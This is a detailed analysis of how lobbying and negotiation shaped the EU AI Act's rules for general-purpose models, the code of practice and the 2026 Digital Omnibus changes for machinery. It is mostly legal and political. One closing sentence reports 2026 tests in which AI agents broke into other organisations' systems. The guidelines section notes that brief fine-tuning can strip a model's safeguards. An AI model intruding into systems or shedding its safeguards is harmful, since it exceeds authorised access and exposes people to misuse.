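When the trilogue began in June 2023, Parliament wanted binding duties for every foundation model, and the Council wanted the Commission to work out the details later. During the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for models out of the Act. The final Act has two tiers, with stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

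### European companies join the opposition

At the end of June 2023, executives of about 150 European companies signed an open letter against Parliament's text. They objected that the text would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of their use, and predicted a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and America. The letter's three initiators were the chairman of Airbus, an investor in technology start-ups, and Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs.

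O was by then an adviser to Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that April to build large language models. While in government in 2022, he had called for more regulation, even if that meant different rules in Europe and the US, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). The group also reports that France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues. He sat on an official committee on generative AI with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and representatives of Google and Meta.

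Mistral had only 22 employees, but its representatives met the head of the Commission department responsible for the AI Act about two months after its founding. President Macron also invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards, on 15 June, that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. He posted this five months before France took its hardest line on the Act, so it is evidence of access to Macron but not of who shaped that position.

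In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's retreat in August. In lobby papers obtained by the campaign group LobbyControl, the company argued that the EU should regulate AI applications but not the models.

### The non-paper of November 2023

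In October 2023, the Spanish presidency proposed stricter rules for "very capable foundation models", including checks by outside experts. France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules for any foundation model. Their representatives said so in a Council working group on 9 November, according to Wang. Agence Europe called the new position a U-turn, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over it.

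Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in a two-page non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to produce a model card describing a model's capabilities and limits, with details such as its number of parameters, its intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, and a sanctions system could be introduced only after repeated breaches and an impact assessment.

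They also rejected a two-tier approach. According to The Decoder, their reason was that customers might trust smaller European providers less if a code bound only the large, mainly American ones. This worry is reasonable, but it was also an argument for sparing the largest models the strictest rules.

Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) reported that the paper was expected to speed up the negotiations. Instead, it put the whole law at risk. Four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the population, so they needed only one more government to block the Act.

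The start-ups' requests came before the non-paper and matched its main argument, but Microsoft also made this argument. According to minutes of a March 2023 meeting, it asked the Commission to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". The non-paper similarly says that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". The three governments also had industrial aims. In April 2023, before most of Aleph Alpha's meetings, officials at the German economy ministry were already recommending that the ministry raise its profile in AI. Mistral's position differed from the non-paper on one important point, since Mensch said in November that regulators should concentrate on the most powerful models.

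### From 10^26 to 10^25 in eight days

The negotiators sought a compromise that imposed binding but light duties on models. The presidency's text of 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), contained "only very limited obligations" and relied on codes of practice to spell them out. It presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training had used more than 10^26 operations, and that it had a significant impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

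Microsoft may have suggested measuring compute. According to Wang, its paper of 13 October proposed a compute threshold to separate ordinary foundation models from advanced ones, before any known EU draft included such a number. But on 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU draft used the same figure a month later, so the American order is the simplest explanation for the number, and perhaps for the method too. Google had opposed the tier altogether, comparing it to regulating how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

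The negotiators' next text, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dates from 6 December. It made four important changes:

- The compute threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25.
- The presumption based on 10,000 business users disappeared.
- The duty to evaluate a model, which had applied to all general-purpose models, now applied only to those with systemic risk.
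- Most duties no longer applied to open-source models without systemic risk.

The first change made the law stricter. By outside estimates, OpenAI had trained GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, with about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded it. The other three changes mostly helped smaller providers. Mistral, which released its models openly and trained them with far less compute, benefited from the new exemptions for evaluation and open-source models. It had lobbied in this area, and Wang reports that it met members of Parliament three times in October, mainly about open source. But American companies and the German AI Association had also wanted lighter rules for open-source models, and the drafts do not record who proposed the exemption.

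Governments got less from the final deal than the non-paper demanded:

| Request in the non-paper | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Regulate applications, not models | Refused: models have their own chapter of binding duties |
| No two-tier approach | Refused: models with systemic risk have extra duties |
| Codes of conduct | Partly granted: a voluntary code helps providers comply with binding duties |
| Model cards | Partly granted: providers must write technical documentation, which is more detailed |
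| No sanctions at first | Partly granted: the duties applied from August 2025, fines only from August 2026 |

Companies were happier with the result than one would expect from this table. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis credited "significant improvements on the finish line". They cared more about where the threshold was set than about whether there was one. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only GPT-4 exceeded it, so neither company had to meet the stricter duties.

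### Did start-ups succeed where American companies had failed?

Wang's thesis argues that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha helped weaken the AI Act's duties. It uses process tracing, which reconstructs a sequence of events to test which explanation fits each step. Before June 2023, American companies lobbied heavily, but Parliament still adopted strict duties. Mistral and Aleph Alpha joined the lobbying after June, and by December the legislators had dropped many of those duties.

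Wang tests three explanations for the difference:

- The start-ups had privileged access to their own governments. Wang accepts this explanation.
- They used different arguments or tactics. Wang rejects it, because both groups warned that strict rules would damage Europe's competitiveness and both combined private meetings with public pressure.
- Officials found them more credible, because they competed with the American companies and stood for European technology. Wang finds indirect support for this but admits that the documents do not show whom officials believed.

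The access is well documented, and the point about credibility is plausible. The Commission noted in its briefing for a meeting with Mistral that 73% of foundation models came from the US and 15% from China, and it treated dependence on them as a risk. Officials are more likely to be persuaded by a warning about European competitiveness when it comes from a company they hope will reduce that dependence.

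But the comparison has a serious weakness, because the start-ups began lobbying in the same month that the negotiations moved from Parliament to the trilogue. Parliament could adopt its position in June without any government's agreement, but in the trilogue it needed the agreement of the Council, whose position had been more lenient from the start. Some retreat was therefore likely even without Mistral. Wang also measures the retreat from Parliament's position, which makes it look larger than it would from a midpoint between the two institutions.

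American companies probably had access to national governments. Wang finds few records of direct contact, but governments often don't publish records of such meetings, and papers released by Sweden show that Google, Microsoft and Meta were writing to governments during the trilogue. Since these companies wanted much the same as the start-ups, the final text cannot show whose lobbying worked.

The distinction blurred further in February 2024, when Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and an investment of €15 million. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the negotiations had noticed the large American companies lobbying less towards the end. That fits the suspicion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that these companies lobbied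 less because they saw others making their case.

The start-ups probably gave France and Germany a domestic reason to resist, which helped to lighten the duties for models below the threshold. The hopes behind that resistance were only partly fulfilled. By January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), well-financed start-ups in Germany and the UK had faltered or stopped making major models, leaving Mistral as Europe's main contender.

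### What the final definitions cover

The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of systems, regardless of how the provider sells or releases it. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

In the AI Act, "systemic risk" has a narrower meaning than in everyday language. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

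The draft of 6 December had "and" where the law has "or", so a risk would have needed both wide reach and foreseeable harm to count as systemic. The final wording can cover a model with few users that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon.

A model enters the top tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. Wang mistakenly describes this figure as a speed. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

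Developers can estimate the total with a common rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Above 10^25? |
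|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

These are roughly the figures for two of Meta's Llama 3 models. The smaller model would have needed about 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Under the November draft's threshold of 10^26, neither model would have been in the top tier on compute alone.

The provider of the larger model has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It also has to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks. The provider can argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk, but must provide the evidence.

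Compute is useful as a threshold because a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas capability tests come later and are easier to dispute. But it is only a rough indicator of what a model can do. If better methods let a company match the larger model with a quarter of the compute, training would take 9.5 × 10^24 operations and the new model would fall just below the threshold. Google made a similar point with its crash-test comparison, though the Act uses compute mainly to decide which models need testing.

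The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The figure of 10,000 business users remains in the criteria as a sign of wide reach. A popular model below 10^25 can therefore still leave the lower tier, but only if the Commission designates it.

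### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or information for the companies that build on their models. This exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the provider publishes the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. These providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

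The exemption for open models affects the 12-person firm that builds a CV-ranking tool on someone else's language model. The provider of a closed model has to explain the model's capabilities and limits to the firm. If the firm instead uses an open model with 70 billion parameters, it can run its own tests but has no right to that explanation. It still has all the high-risk duties for the ranking tool, so the exemption brings back some of the problem that Parliament's 2023 text was meant to solve.

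There is still a good case for the exemption. A university group that publishes a model for free may have no staff to write documentation for companies it has no contact with, and anyone can examine the published model. This argument is weaker for a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its other services, but the exemption does not distinguish between developers by size.

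### The guidelines of July 2025

The only figure the Act gives for the size of a general-purpose model is in a recital, which mentions a billion parameters. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission had suggested 10^22 in an April consultation paper, so the final threshold is ten times higher and leaves out more small models. It is unclear who persuaded the Commission to raise it.

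A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens uses 8.4 × 10^22 operations and falls just short. With 3 trillion tokens it would use about 1.3 × 10^23 and probably be covered. But the figure is only an indication. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took more compute, because its task is narrow. The French draft of 2022 had listed speech recognition as an example of a general-purpose function.

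Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original figure is unknown, the company can use a third of the relevant threshold instead.

Suppose the 12-person firm further trains the 405-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of CVs and job descriptions. By the same formula, this takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations. One third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than 50,000 times as much. The firm therefore has no duties as a model provider, only those for its high-risk tool.

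The rule protects small firms from duties they could not meet, and few companies will ever reach the limit. However, compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. A company can remove a model's safeguards against dangerous requests with a short round of extra training that stays far below the one-third limit.

These thresholds probably still applied in late 2026. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal did not change the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can change it separately through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that Parliament and the Council can reject. The 10^23 and one-third figures would be easier to change because they are only in guidelines.

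### How discrimination left the main list of risks

The Act requires providers to assess systemic risks but does not specify in detail which risks to assess or how. The code of practice is meant to supply that detail. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the code as a way to help companies comply while other bodies develop technical standards. The code can also go well beyond the Act. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the Act contains little about malicious misuse of AI agents, while the code requires extensive measures against misuse.

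Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the code in September 2024, with feedback from about 1,000 participants. Their list of risks that every provider in the top tier has to assess became shorter:

| Version | Risks on the main list |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
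| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four |

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, describes how Google and Microsoft sent governments papers arguing, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move to the optional risks. The third draft of the code moved it there, so providers would have to consider it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

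This evidence is much better than the evidence for most claims of influence over the Act, because the companies made a specific request and the drafters did exactly what they asked. The identical wording suggests that the companies coordinated, although both could have copied a trade association's paper. The two papers may therefore represent a single request.

The companies also had a legal argument, that systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities and discrimination is not. A simple regression model can discriminate against job applicants just as a large language model can. But the negotiators' compromise of 6 December 2023 included a recital that listed "harmful bias and discrimination" among the systemic risks, and the final Act kept it. The drafters could have defended either including or excluding discrimination, which makes it more plausible that lobbying decided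 the outcome.

The final code partly reversed the change. Discrimination is still not on the main list, but providers must look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and manage any they find. They have more discretion than under the second draft because they decide for themselves whether discrimination by their model is a systemic risk.

Companies also got weaker wording on copyright. The second draft would have required them to check the legal status of data sets they got from others, while the third required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

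### Who could speak to the drafters

Model providers attended special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported invitees. About 350 other organisations took part mainly in large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance, voted on them and reacted with emojis. Campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

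Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true, but a participant has more influence in a small workshop than in an online meeting of several hundred people. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. The separate workshops are hard to reconcile with the second claim. The Commission could have argued instead that it needed to ask the companies which measures were technically feasible, since only they had built such models.

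In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. The US government had also written to the Commission to oppose the code.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also questioned the independence of the consultants who supported the drafting and took the matter to the European Ombudsman, according to Euronews (2025). One, Wavestone, helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, a partner of several large model providers. The third, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members.

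These ties are real, but the case that they created a conflict of interest is weaker than the complaint about the workshops. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two groups that such ties do not automatically create a conflict, though they could be politically problematic. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised comments. Summarising hundreds of comments can affect which ones the drafters notice, but there is no evidence that the consultants favoured their clients.

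### Who signed

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

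Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it. The Commission says this means less paperwork and more legal certainty. Large companies had leverage during the drafting because the code would have been of little use if none of them signed it. Google cast doubt on its participation before signing.

There is also a dispute about whether a provider that follows the code always complies with the Act. The Act requires providers to document a model's energy consumption, but a member of Parliament complained that the code allows exceptions. The European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*.

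Meta did not sign the code of practice. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist had said it would not sign without significant changes. The drafters then made several changes that the industry wanted, but Meta still declined. It has the same legal duties as the companies that signed, and must show the Commission in another way that it meets them.

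## The 2026 change to "safety component" and the machinery exemption

Manufacturers that build AI into physical products had more at stake in the Digital Omnibus on AI than in the dispute over general-purpose models, which mainly concerned software companies. The Omnibus reworded the definition of a safety component, took machinery out of most of the AI Act and postponed the high-risk duties. The new definition excludes less than it appears to, because AI that would endanger people if it failed is still a safety component. The machinery exemption goes further, but the Commission has to write similar requirements into machinery law.

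### How a product becomes high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to, even if its use is not on the list in Annex III. Article 6(1) sets two conditions:

- The system is a safety component of a product that falls under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or it is such a product itself.
- That product has to undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale.

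An AI system that stops lift doors from closing on passengers can meet both conditions, but one that chooses the music in the lift does not meet the first.

Some safety laws complicate the second condition by letting manufacturers check their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU accepts as proof of compliance. The recitals of the EU's amending regulation confirm that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI. But they can use it only if they also apply standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Until those standards or specifications exist, a manufacturer that would normally check its own product has to pay an outside body to do it.

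Annex I has two sections, and a product's duties under the AI Act depend on which one lists its safety law. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows both lists before and after the amendment. Before it, Section A listed twelve laws, on machinery, toys, recreational boats, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and diagnostic tests. Products covered by Section A are subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties in addition to their own safety law.

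Section B mostly contains transport laws for vehicles such as cars, trains and aircraft. An AI system in one of these products can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to its provider. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under the transport laws. Car safety law therefore governs the AI in a car's emergency brake. Since July 2026, machinery law has governed AI in machinery in the same way, because legislators moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

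### The old and new definitions

Under the old definition, a component qualified as a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure endangered people or property. The amendment clarifies the first condition and leaves the second unchanged.

| | Before the amendment | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety function | Qualifies, but the Act does not define the term | Qualifies if the intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety |
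| Dangerous failure | Qualifies if failure endangers people or property | The same |
| User assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience and quality control | No special rule | Does not qualify if the system serves only non-safety aspects of these, unless its failure would endanger health and safety |
| Products that need outside approval only for other reasons, such as radio interference | No special rule | Do not meet the second condition of Article 6(1) |

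A component can only have lost its status as a safety component if it contributed to safety in some way, its provider did not intend it to, and its failure would not endanger anyone. For example, an AI system that assigns passengers to lifts by destination also prevents crowding, so a cautious lawyer might have thought that it fulfilled a safety function under the old wording. Under the new wording it is clearly not a safety component, because its maker sells it only to shorten queues and people would just wait longer if it broke down.

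According to the recitals, the definition changed because the old one was uncertain and risked making too many systems high-risk. The recitals add that AI does not fulfil a safety function just because it is inside a regulated product. This helps manufacturers that, as a precaution, would otherwise have treated borderline systems as high-risk.

Providers can influence the first test by how they describe a product, but they have much less control over the second. If a malfunction could injure someone, the product is a safety component even if the manufacturer describes it as a convenience feature.

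### A robot arm with two AI systems

Suppose a robot arm works next to people in a factory, and machinery law requires an outside body to assess it. One AI system monitors the area through a camera and stops the arm when it comes within 50 cm of someone's hand. Another adjusts the arm's speed to save energy and increase output.

The vision system is a safety component under both definitions. Its purpose is to prevent injuries, and if it fails, the arm keeps moving towards the hand.

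The speed system is harder to classify. Suppose the vision system takes 0.4 seconds to react, and the arm then stops almost at once. At its normal speed of 1 metre per second, the arm travels about 40 cm before stopping, 10 cm short of the hand. If the speed system malfunctions and doubles the speed, the arm needs about 80 cm to stop, so it hits the hand. The speed system is therefore a safety component too, even though its only purpose is to optimise performance.

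The manufacturer can change this by adding a non-AI speed limiter that keeps the arm below 1.2 metres per second. The arm then travels at most 48 cm and stops in time. If the AI speed system malfunctioned, it would waste energy or slow production but not injure anyone, so it is no longer a safety component.

| System | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Vision system that stops the arm | Safety component | Safety component |
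| Speed system without a separate limiter | Safety component | Safety component |
| Speed system with a reliable limiter | Probably not, but open to argument | Not a safety component |

The new wording settles only the last case. It also gives manufacturers a reason to add the limiter, which is good for the people who work next to the arm.

Parliament's first version of the exception was more lenient. It would have applied unless a failure would "directly create risks to health or safety", so the maker of the speed system could have argued that the risk was indirect because the vision system was supposed to stop the arm. The final text omits "directly".

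### What the Commission must add to machinery law

Because machinery is now in Section B, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to neither of the robot arm's systems. Article 6(1) still determines whether they are high-risk, and the new machinery rules will apply only to high-risk systems.

The Commission must add these rules to the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, through delegated acts. The rules must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. They must also reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its provisions on quality management, log storage, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

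The maker of the vision system should therefore have much the same work as before, but under one law. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) similarly said that the change affects how manufacturers get AI-enabled machinery assessed but does not create immediate new obligations for all machinery.

The Commission does not have to copy the AI Act's duties for deployers, which would have required the factory to assign competent, trained people to oversee a high-risk system. Workplace safety law may fill much of that gap. The Commission does not have to copy the Act's fines either, so penalties will depend on machinery law.

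The bigger risk is that the Commission will be late. It has missed deadlines under the AI Act before. If it misses this one, the AI Act's duties will not come back into force for machinery in the meantime. The robot arm would still have to meet the ordinary machinery rules, but its maker would have no specific legal duty to, for example, check the quality of the vision system's training data. Parliament or the Council could also cause a delay by rejecting the Commission's text.

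Manufacturers will at least be able to use standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them not to wait for either set of standards, because they must assess risks anyway, based on current technical standards, and should follow the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

### Which institution introduced each change

The Council of the European Union's four-column document of 8 May 2026, the day after the political deal, shows that the Commission proposed the delay and that the provision moving machinery began as a much broader amendment by Parliament.

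| Change | Commission, November 2025 | Council, 13 March 2026 | Parliament, 26 March 2026 | Agreed text, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Proposed as the latest dates | Fixed dates | Fixed dates | Fixed dates |
| New definition of "safety component" | No | No | No, but a narrower test in Article 6(1) | Yes |
| Exception for assistance and optimisation | No | No | Yes, unless failure directly creates risks | Yes, unless failure would endanger health and safety |
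| Move to Section B | No | No | All twelve laws | Machinery only |
| Power to remove duplicate duties for products in Section A | No | No | No | Yes |

In 2023, Parliament wanted to extend the Act more than any other institution did. Three years later, it proposed removing every product in Section A, from toys to medical devices, from the Act's direct requirements, while allowing the Commission to add AI requirements to the separate product laws. The final text is stricter for machinery, because it requires the Commission to add them.

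The disagreement over Annex I delayed the whole package. Negotiators had been expected to finish in late April, according to *Digital omnibus on AI agreement* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. They reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks in the third trilogue, as Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reported. Neither side could delay much longer, because the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August. Moving only machinery was an obvious compromise between moving twelve laws and moving none.

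The new power in Article 2(13) to remove duplicate duties looks like part of the same compromise. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to identify cases in which a law in Section A already protects people at least as well as a duty in the AI Act, and it can then limit that duty. Makers of lifts, toys and medical devices therefore have a reason to keep lobbying, although the Commission may not reduce the overall level of protection.

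It is harder to say who wrote the new definition. The four-column document gives the origin of many passages, but not of this one. The wording is in none of the three opening positions, so it must have entered the text in the six weeks between Parliament's vote and the deal. The idea of excluding assistance and optimisation clearly came from Parliament, but the test of intended purpose could have come from any of the three institutions, or from a company that one of them had spoken to.

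### Who had asked for the changes

The request for a delay is the easiest to trace because it was specific and came before the Commission's proposal. In July 2025, the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year pause. That November, the Commission proposed to postpone the duties by up to 16 months for the sensitive uses in Annex III and 12 months for AI in products, which is between half and two thirds of the time the companies wanted.

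Governments wanted a delay too, and the missing standards gave them a good reason. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects their views from late February. Denmark wanted "a targeted extension of deadlines" to remain the main objective, and Ireland preferred fixed dates because they gave companies legal certainty. The letter probably helped put a delay on the agenda, but the Commission might have proposed one without it.

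Some manufacturers wanted the law itself to change. Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, said in July 2025 that he had not signed the letter because it did not go far enough. VDMA, the German machine builders' association, wanted machinery law to govern AI in machines, and its members got roughly that. VDMA could plausibly have influenced the change, but its support does not show who wrote Parliament's amendment, which also covered eleven other laws. Members of Parliament who wanted simpler rules could have reached the same position on their own.

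Germany's government had sent a position paper on 23 October 2025, four weeks before the Commission's proposal. But the Council's mandate proposed no changes to the treatment of machinery or the definition of a safety component. If Germany or any other government wanted those changes, it had not persuaded the rest by March.

Campaigners concentrated on American technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (January 2026) compared the Commission's proposals on AI and data protection with position papers from companies and their associations. The two groups concluded that the Commission had adopted key messages from Google, Microsoft and Meta. They also reported that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying had risen by a third since 2023, to €151 million. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus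 was written by the industry* (2026) identifies eight major changes, seven of them close to the positions of large technology companies.

Some of the matches on data protection are close. DigitalEurope wanted coded data not to count as personal data when the recipient cannot reasonably identify anyone, and the Commission proposed something very similar. A weaker match concerns people's requests for access to their data. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse if answering took disproportionate effort, whereas the Commission proposed to let them refuse if the person was abusing the right of access. The groups themselves attribute a proposal on automated decisions mainly to insurers.

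The analysis can't explain the change to "safety component" or the machinery exemption because it examines the Commission's proposal, which contained neither. It was published ten weeks before Parliament voted for its amendments. American companies that sell AI for hiring or credit scoring had an interest in the delay, but the machinery exemption mainly helps companies that make machines, so the Omnibus as a whole was not just a success for Big Tech.

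The two groups also found that Google, Microsoft and Meta were meeting far-right groups in Parliament more often, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory attributed this largely to the far right's support for the Commission's deregulation plans. If so, the meetings may have changed few votes. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published the groups' allegations with companies' responses.

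### Duplicate rules and missing standards

Manufacturers had a reasonable case against the old rules, because a company that made both a robot arm and its AI safety system could have needed separate assessments under the AI Act and machinery law. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explainer by the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, says that in principle the change spares such a company from doing both. Parliament argued in its amendments that overlapping rules raised costs without improving safety.

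Legislators were less consistent in the final text. One recital describes the AI Act as complementing the product laws "without duplicating them", because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on the model. Five recitals later, they justify the machinery exemption by saying the two laws "might lead to overlaps". The original Act let manufacturers build its risk and quality checks into the systems they already used for other laws, which should have removed some duplication. Legislators could have relied on this for machinery, as they did for lifts and toys.

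The exemption also creates problems for companies. A supplier whose vision system works in both robot arms and lifts now has to follow machinery law for one and the AI Act for the other. If the Commission words the two sets of requirements differently, the supplier could face more paperwork than before. Different authorities may also supervise the two products, and they could interpret the requirements differently.

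In a briefing on the Omnibus, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) warned that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original negotiations. The history of Annex I supports this, because an exemption for one industry makes it harder to refuse others. Once Parliament had proposed to reopen the list, negotiators had to discuss all twelve laws, and the eleven that stayed in Section A got a new procedure for reducing their duties.

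Without standards for the AI Act, a manufacturer has to work out for itself what "accurate" or "robust" means for its product, and it may lose the option of checking its own compliance. This was a better argument for a delay than for an exemption, because the standards would have solved the problem for machinery too. Denmark wanted the Commission to publish its guidance at least six months before the high-risk duties start, so that companies would have time to use it. The final law sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws, a year before the duties for products apply.

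### How a delay differs from a narrower definition

The high-risk duties now start on two dates:

| Systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The narrower definition of "safety component" will have a more lasting effect than the delay to the high-risk duties. An AI system that stops lift doors from closing on people will face those duties a year later than planned, while one that assigns passengers to lifts will not face them unless legislators change the definition again.

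By this comparison, the main effect of the Omnibus on most dangerous products is to give their manufacturers more time to comply. The definition still covers AI whose failure could injure someone. Machinery makers should face similar requirements by the same date as makers of other Annex I products, but under a different law.

The delay could last much longer than a year for some products, however, because the exemption for models already on sale applies to them as well as to CV-ranking tools. A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a new AI lift-door system in July 2028 could keep selling it unchanged until 2038 without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the original date, the system would have had to comply from the start.

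This also gives the manufacturer a reason not to improve safety. If it finds a better way to detect a child's hand between the doors, using it might count as a significant change and bring in all the high-risk duties, which the manufacturer can avoid by keeping the old design. The narrower definition does not have this problem, because the system that assigns passengers stays outside the high-risk category however often its maker improves it.

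## How much AI the definitions cover in practice

Published estimates of the share of AI that is high-risk range from 5% to 58%. They differ mostly because researchers counted different things, applied different versions of the law, and treated products they could not classify in different ways. For general-purpose models, the hardest question is when the law begins to apply. For example, lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests like those in 2026 in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

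### Estimates of the high-risk share

The Commission estimated in its 2021 impact assessment that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The estimate applied to the original proposal, which had no exemption for minor tasks.

In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German organisation appliedAI tested drafts of the AI Act on 106 AI systems for business functions. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not decide on the other 40%, so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. It singled out critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement as unclear areas.

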